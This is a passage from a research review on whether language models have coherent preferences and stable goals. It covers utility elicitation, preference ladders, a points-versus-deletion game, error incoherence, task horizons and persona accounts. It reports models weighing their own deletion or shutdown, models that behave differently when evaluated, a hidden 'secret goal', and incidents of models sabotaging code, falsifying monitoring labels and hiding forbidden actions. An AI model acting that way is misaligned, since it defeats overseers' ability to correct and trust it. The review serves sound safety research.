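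Mazeika and colleagues checked transitivity by drawing random sets of three outcomes and counting how often a model's preferences went in a circle. Answering by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The rate was below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models got larger.

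The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treated confident choices as a sign that a model had preferences about most pairs, and found that larger models were more confident. But a forced choice can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because either could produce an even split between "A" and "B".

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, and that developers should try to control these values directly instead of only training models to give acceptable answers. Some of the values were disturbing. Under its fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

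One result from Mazeika and colleagues fits the unified model badly. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply over the first months of delay and slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides every sum by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, since the later sum is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it plans to wait for the $1,500. But when the year is up, it will take the $1,000 instead. An agent whose goals persist over time would not do this. The researchers compared only immediate money with delayed money, so they didn't observe such a reversal, but they found that the hyperbolic curve fitted better in larger models.

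### Strengthening one option in steps

Consistent answers about a fixed list of outcomes can always be turned into a utility function, but that function may be of little use for predicting preferences about other outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A second model checked that the steps were in a sensible order, after which 100 of 146 ladders remained.

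The researchers compared every ladder step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model chooses an outcome over some alternative, it should choose a better version of that outcome at least as often. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of comparisons in which the model never chooses a step less often than the step before it.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
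| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

In an example from MINT, the laboratory where Ajayi and Chowdhury work, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between different amounts of human happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose human happiness when the amount rose from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

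A ladder tests for circular preferences where they are most likely, among outcomes that are close in value. For example, a model might prefer step 4 to step 3 and step 3 to the alligator, but prefer the alligator to step 4. Random sets of three outcomes will rarely reveal such a circle, because most of them contain outcomes that differ a great deal and are easy to rank. A ladder also tests whether the model responds consistently to a reason. If happiness is what makes an outcome attractive, more happiness should not make it less so. It can also detect inconsistencies that involve no circle, such as a model choosing step 4 over the alligator half the time but step 5 only 48% of the time.

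When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97% of the time on average. This rules out one defence of the fitted utilities, which is that a higher step could win less often if its utility had a higher mean but varied much more between answers. If that were the explanation, the models should often have chosen the worse step in these comparisons.

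Strict monotonicity is a harsh measure because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, and some neighbouring steps may have been too similar for a model to distinguish. But it also gives a perfect score to a model that chooses the alligator every time, whatever the amount of happiness. That may be coherent, but it shows nothing about how the model responds to happiness. With reasoning on, fewer of the GPT-5.4 models' comparisons showed a reliable upward trend (for Standard, the share fell from 77% to 66%), so part of the improvement in the table may come from models that stopped responding to the steps.

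The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Mini was more coherent than the larger Standard model in both conditions, and Nano with reasoning was more coherent than Standard without it. However, developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were less coherent about religion and personal freedom than about life and species, perhaps because people disagree more about those subjects in the training text. The finding is only suggestive, because the three categories had just one, three and four ladders.

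A model's position on the ladder still helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. A single ranking is therefore a fair approximation of these models' answers, but it fails too often between similar options to be treated as exact.

### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

A model's ranking of answers might be perfect and still not influence anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an influence in seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

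They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking and the other offered one near the bottom. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the prizes. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

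| Difference between the prompts | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, not a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, not "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, not an unspecified one | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their essays. This was still true when the gap in utility between the two prizes was larger, and when the models reasoned before writing. Their essays were no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

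The equal quality of the two entries is hard to explain as utility maximization. If the model did not mind effort, it would do its best for any prize it wanted, but then an appeal for effort could not have improved its work, and the appeal improved it a great deal. If the model did mind effort, it should have worked harder for the better prize. Disbelief in the promise does not seem to explain the result either, because the quality of the work fell when the cause was harmful, even though the sponsor was just as fictional. So a consequence mentioned in a prompt can change how well a model writes, but its place in the model's elicited ranking does not seem to matter. The response to harmful causes may come from training against particular kinds of request, which would not require a utility function.

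Zhou and Ackerman infer that elicited preferences are not desires that motivate a model, but they tested only one kind of behaviour and left out the most capable models because of the cost. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had earlier found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore be a better predictor of what a model recommends or refuses than of how well it performs a task.

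Games are another test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers, then uses them to predict the results of games in which players affect their own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment. It compares predictions with results only in the final round, so how far ahead a model plans can't explain a failure. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings. For the partner and the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model.

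These results limit what one can conclude from a high prediction score. A fitted utility function may summarize a model's answers well because the model has learned what a consistent person would say to such questions, or because some internal ranking produces the answers. The score is the same in both cases, so only behaviour in a different setting can distinguish the two explanations.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

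*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models' preferences extend beyond questionnaires, because it made models carry out what they chose. It tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task in the first, between two questions to answer in the second, and between two professional assignments to start in the third. The researchers cut off the professional work early to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

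Most models were more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This held when both kinds of task required the same amount of text, so length alone does not explain the difference. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. By the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar but less uncomfortable one only about 14% of the time.

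The models' preference for contemplative writing appeared both in free essays and in choices between questions. Wang and colleagues let each model write 20 essays about anything it liked, and a labelling model described 84% of the essays as contemplative. They then wrote questions that would elicit this kind of writing, and nearly every model preferred answering them to answering any type of question that people had asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that nobody trained the models' taste for abstract reflection or their aversion to tedious work on purpose, because training for helpfulness doesn't obviously explain the first and a preference for tedious work would be more useful to developers than the second.

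Circular preferences also became rarer as capability rose. Across all 20 models, the correlation between capability and the frequency of circles was −0.67 for questions. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first (or second), which produces circles by itself. Without those models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. For professional assignments, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because an agent whose choices depend on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the reason. That is correct as a description of behaviour, but if the trend comes mostly from weak models that pick by position, it is weak evidence about whether the strongest models will become more coherent still.

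The choices in this study had real but small consequences, since they determined only which task the model would do next. None of the experiments shows that a model would give up something else to get a task it prefers, or that its preferences about tasks and about the state of the world belong to the same ordering, as they would in a unified agent.

### Trading points against deletion

A single preference ordering has to settle trade-offs between different kinds of things. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. They told each model to maximize its points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. One variant replaced the penalty with a reward of free time for choosing 2. The researchers varied the severity of each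 penalty, or the amount of free time, from 0 to 10 and ran every version 50 times.

The scale for deletion seems to have worked as a probability, so a model's choices can show how bad it treated deletion as being, measured in points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the third point while the risk of deletion was 40% or less, and gave it up at 50%. If deletion is as bad as losing D points, accepting a 40% risk to gain one point makes sense only if 0.4 × D is at most 1, and refusing a 50% risk makes sense only if 0.5 × D is at least 1. So this model behaved as if deletion were as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point at a risk of only 10%, which implies that it treated deletion as at least as bad as losing 10 points.

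Mikaelson and colleagues classified only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as coherent trade-offs, in which the model's choices shifted smoothly or switched at a definite threshold. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none. They conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

This conclusion is too strong for many of the 26 cases. A model that always chooses 3 may prefer more points, as the prompt told it to, and have no preference about oversight or free time. Opus 4.1 always chose 3 for shutdown, and a utility function that ignores shutdown represents those choices perfectly. The 22 of 48 combinations in which choices changed irregularly as the stakes rose are stronger evidence, though they include small reversals that could be due to chance.

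Survival in the game can also matter for its own sake or as a way to earn points later. To separate the two, the researchers told the models that it was the final round, so a deleted model would miss no future points. The models' choices still didn't match those of an agent trying only to collect points. This counts against reading every refusal to risk deletion as instrumental convergence.

### Separating what a model believes from what it wants

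In all of these experiments except the points game, the model knew what it would get. Most real decisions involve uncertainty, so an observer has to work out both the agent's beliefs and its preferences. A doctor who rarely orders treatment may think the disease is unlikely or may think treatment has serious drawbacks. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows with simulated data that many pairs of beliefs and utilities fit a realistic number of choices under uncertainty almost equally well.

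In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for their beliefs separately from their decisions. They used simplified medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. A model read a patient's details and gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

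The researchers used these answers to estimate how large a penalty the model attached to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral, and p is the probability of illness. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for diagnosing the condition, 4p for ruling it out and always 0.5 for deferring. A model with these penalties should rule the condition out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between.

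The table shows how many of each model's decisions matched the best choice according to its stated probabilities and three estimates of its costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
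| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The costs the models stated were a poor guide to their preferences, and usually exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. The inferred costs were a much better guide. But in some of the tasks the models deferred almost every time, and any estimate that assigns deferral a low cost will match those decisions. The figures in the middle column may therefore overstate how carefully the models weighed costs.

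The last column shows a problem for the unified model. The delivery robot changes roads when its belief about the bridge changes, but its preferences stay the same. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models' inferred preferences changed too, and the models acted as if deferring had become less desirable. When the researchers assumed that accurate probabilities would change only a model's beliefs, their predictions of how much its decisions would improve were useless, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also used the preferences they inferred after adding the probabilities.

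Prompts that specified the costs usually moved a model's inferred preferences in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred preferences moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of cases.

These findings depend on whether the model acts on the probabilities it states. A companion study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tests this without assuming anything about the model's utilities. If a stated probability includes everything the model knows about whether a patient is ill, then also knowing the model's decision should not help predict the illness. The decision did help, so the models knew somewhat more than they stated. For the strongest models the difference was small, which suggests that language models come closer to having one set of beliefs, at least within a single narrow task,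 than to having one set of preferences.

### Replies in defence of coherent preferences

Defenders of elicited utilities can point out that Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value gambles as well as whether their answers form a ranking. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. Larger models also valued intermediate situations according to where they were likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. A memorized list of opinions would be unlikely to produce such results. But the tests only covered answers,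 and a model may calculate an average to answer a question without using it to decide what to do.

One can also reply with evidence closer to behaviour. When the largest models could answer questions freely, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the "A or B" format. But the choices were hypothetical, so the result doesn't contradict what Zhou and Ackerman found when models had work to do.

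Defenders can also argue that imperfect preferences are still useful, and the medical study supports this. No model was fully consistent, but the preferences that Yamin and colleagues inferred helped to predict how much a model would improve when it was prompted to use specific costs. The correlation was 0.56 if they assumed that the model adopted those costs exactly, and 0.91 if they used the costs it appeared to adopt. An engineer can use the inferred preferences to estimate how far a model's priorities differ from a hospital's without believing that the model is a utility maximizer.

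The most direct way to answer the objection that utilities only summarize a model's answers is to find the utilities inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Probes can show that the internal activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it when it acts.

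*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks. The probes found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks what a model prefers, even as prompts and situations change those preferences. This is better evidence of a real evaluative mechanism than a good fit to a questionnaire. But the paper starts from the observation that a model can adopt personas with radically different preferences. A model may therefore represent its preferences in a stable way even though the preferences themselves change with the persona it is prompted to adopt.

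## Do language models stay consistent across runs, long tasks and contexts?

A model whose preferences change with the persona it adopts may also behave differently each time it attempts the same task. A unified agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because the same goal causes every failure, while a system with no stable goal should fail in many different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

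### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much runs differ from that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from differences between runs.

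One of their tasks was SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model repairs faults in real software and automated tests check the repair. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed one as 0. Suppose a repair has to pass two tests, and three agents attempt it many times:

| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
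| B | 50% of runs | 50% of runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of runs | 90% of runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but A always fails the same test. For a single test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. With several tests, error incoherence is the chance that another run would pass a test the model has just failed. C has the highest error incoherence because trying again would fix most of its failures.

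### Longer work and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Besides SWE-bench, the tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They usually collected at least 30 runs per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the measure based on the KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

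Error incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or, on SWE-bench, took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer changed in nearly every run.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

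This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A question may have one answer that a short argument supports and several that only a long argument can reach. Long runs on that question would then disagree more, whichever model produced them. A run may also be long because the model has already made a mistake. When the researchers instead allowed the models more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

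Averaging several answers helps more. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers would cut error incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

### Model size and the synthetic optimizer

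The effect of model size depends on the experiment. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as consistent or became less so, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

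The researchers also built a small artificial test. They wrote a program that moves downhill in fixed-length steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, then trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate 20,000 of its paths by predicting the next step. They had each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. A network that had learned the wrong target would on average finish in the wrong place, which is bias, while one that had learned the right target but moved toward it inaccurately would finish at points scattered around it, which is variance.

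Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so their error incoherence was higher. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This is relevant to the theory of mesa-optimizers, in which a trained network pursues a goal of its own. But the networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated runs of one task. A small network may also finish in the wrong place because it can't do the arithmetic, rather than because it has another goal.

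### Whether this is the coherence that matters

The last objection comes from the most detailed critique, RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM also points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 for error incoherence even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. RobertM sees no reason to be reassured by a high score, and reads most of the experiments on model size as showing that coherence stays level or improves as models grow.

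Defenders of the measure can answer that it describes how a model fails, not how often. If a nearly perfect model did pursue the wrong goal, a high score would suggest that it pursued a different wrong goal each time, which is safer than a million copies pursuing the same one. A model that schemed against its developers would produce consistent bad outcomes, so its errors would count as bias.

This defence works only if the test records the outcome that matters. If a delivery robot takes every parcel to a thief by a different road, a test of its routes would show inconsistency even though every parcel ends up in the same place. A schemer that behaves well during tests would make no errors for the measure to classify.

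Error incoherence is also independent of whether preferences are coherent in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. An archer with shaky hands may aim at the same target all day and score close to 1, while someone with circular preferences among three cities may make the same bad swap every time and score 0.

A commenter on RobertM's post described another kind of coherence, which is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Google is probably less coherent in this sense than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more. An argument that AI systems could overpower people depends on what the systems can do, and may not require them to be well organized.

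Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They argue that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time, so a network won't become one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training still produces them. RobertM seems right that the size of the fraction proves little. Hägele and colleagues could still be right that a network learns its target before it learns to pursue it reliably, but supporting that claim requires evidence about training.

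In reply, a member of the team agreed with some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They listed two other kinds of coherence that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one transcript fit together. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" alone, while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised abstract still predicts that advanced systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

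### What longer tasks show

Models have meanwhile become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

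Individual estimates can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on an earlier set of tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the set contained few very long tasks. But the growth in horizons is too large to be noise. If the chance of a mistake that makes the task fail were the same in every hour of work, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance per hour, and a 27-hour horizon about 2.5%.

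These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can make far fewer errors while the remaining ones become less consistent. The horizon alone doesn't show how consistent the errors are. For example, two models could both have a horizon of 27 hours if one completes every 27-hour task in half its attempts, while the other always completes half of those tasks and never the rest. The first model would have an error incoherence of 0.5, and the second would have an error incoherence of 0.

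A model that finishes a 27-hour task must pursue one goal for the whole run. This is good evidence for the unified model's assumption that goals persist, at least within a run. But the goal comes from the instructions, and the next user may give the same model the opposite goal, so success on long tasks doesn't establish whether the model has a goal of its own.

The tasks may also make it easier for a model to keep to its aim. METR (2026) described an earlier set as covering skills for research and software engineering, where a model can learn from a failed test or a crash that it has drifted. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The designs are improving,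 though, and METR rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

### The weights, the conversation or the character

Whether these differences between runs count against a unified agent depends on what the agent is. The agent could be the model's weights, the numbers set in training that stay the same in every conversation. In that case, Sonnet 4's changing answers about disconnection are inconsistencies in a single agent. But if each conversation is a separate agent, the changing answers are more like a disagreement among 30 people. The relevant test would then be whether the errors within one conversation are consistent with each other, which Hägele and colleagues didn't measure.

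A third candidate is a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this account in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to many earlier writers. To predict text well, a network has to model the people in it. For example, to continue a story in which a man secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, the network has to track what each of them knows and wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to someone in a novel, even if it makes little sense to attribute them to the network. On this account, a utility function fitted to a model's answers describes the Assistant.

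The account explains some puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the whole character more malicious. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because a decent programmer might comply with that request.

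Studies of models' internal activity also support this account. Some patterns of activity appear when people in the training text are sarcastic or secretive. When researchers add these patterns to a model's activity, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive.

In another example, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. The model had probably learned it from stories about AI, where it is a standard example. A stated goal may therefore belong to a character the model is temporarily playing.

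Marks and colleagues don't know how complete the account is. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to further them. At the other, it runs the Assistant as an operating system would and has no aims of its own. If the first view were correct, even a perfectly consistent Assistant would be poor evidence about the agent behind it.

### How far a trained character carries over

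If the character is the agent, it is unified only to the extent that its character stays the same in new situations. The evidence on this is mixed. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train the models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits.

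Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, each method targeted a fault that researchers already knew how to measure. Reducing deception this way doesn't show that a model has acquired an honest character that would hold in situations nobody has thought to test.

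Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona account, which Lindsey helped to write, because on that account a lesson about a character should affect everything the character does.

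A more flexible version can accommodate it, since one stable character may behave differently in different settings, such as tests and ordinary use. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain labels to its code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added the labels whenever it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. But the flexible version is harder to refute, because almost any inconsistency could count as part of the character.

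### Why an inconsistent system can still be dangerous

An inconsistent system can do harm without pursuing any lasting goal. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Even rare failures become likely over many runs. If one run in a thousand causes serious damage, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent runs will. The same calculation applies when a criminal repeats a forbidden request until the model complies.

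Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have already aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems. Such incidents are harmful whether or not one persistent goal lies behind them, though investigators may want to know if one does.

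Goals that vary between runs can also be stable within each run. A model that adopts a harmful goal in only one conversation may still be able to pursue it through many hours' worth of work. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right about instrumental goals, runs with quite different aims could have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, so their dangerous behaviour could be consistent even if their final goals seemed random.

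Hägele and colleagues themselves emphasize the last danger, which is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Better training will then make a model do the wrong thing more reliably. They split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because everyone wanted a correct answer or a passed test, but it may be larger elsewhere.

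Suppose a coding agent has a variance of 0.09 and a squared bias of 0.04, and the bias comes entirely from tests that don't check for a security hole. Its error incoherence is about 0.7. If further training cuts the variance to 0.01 but nobody corrects the tests, error incoherence falls to 0.2. The agent now makes fewer errors, but most of the remaining error comes from the same security hole, which it leaves open every time.
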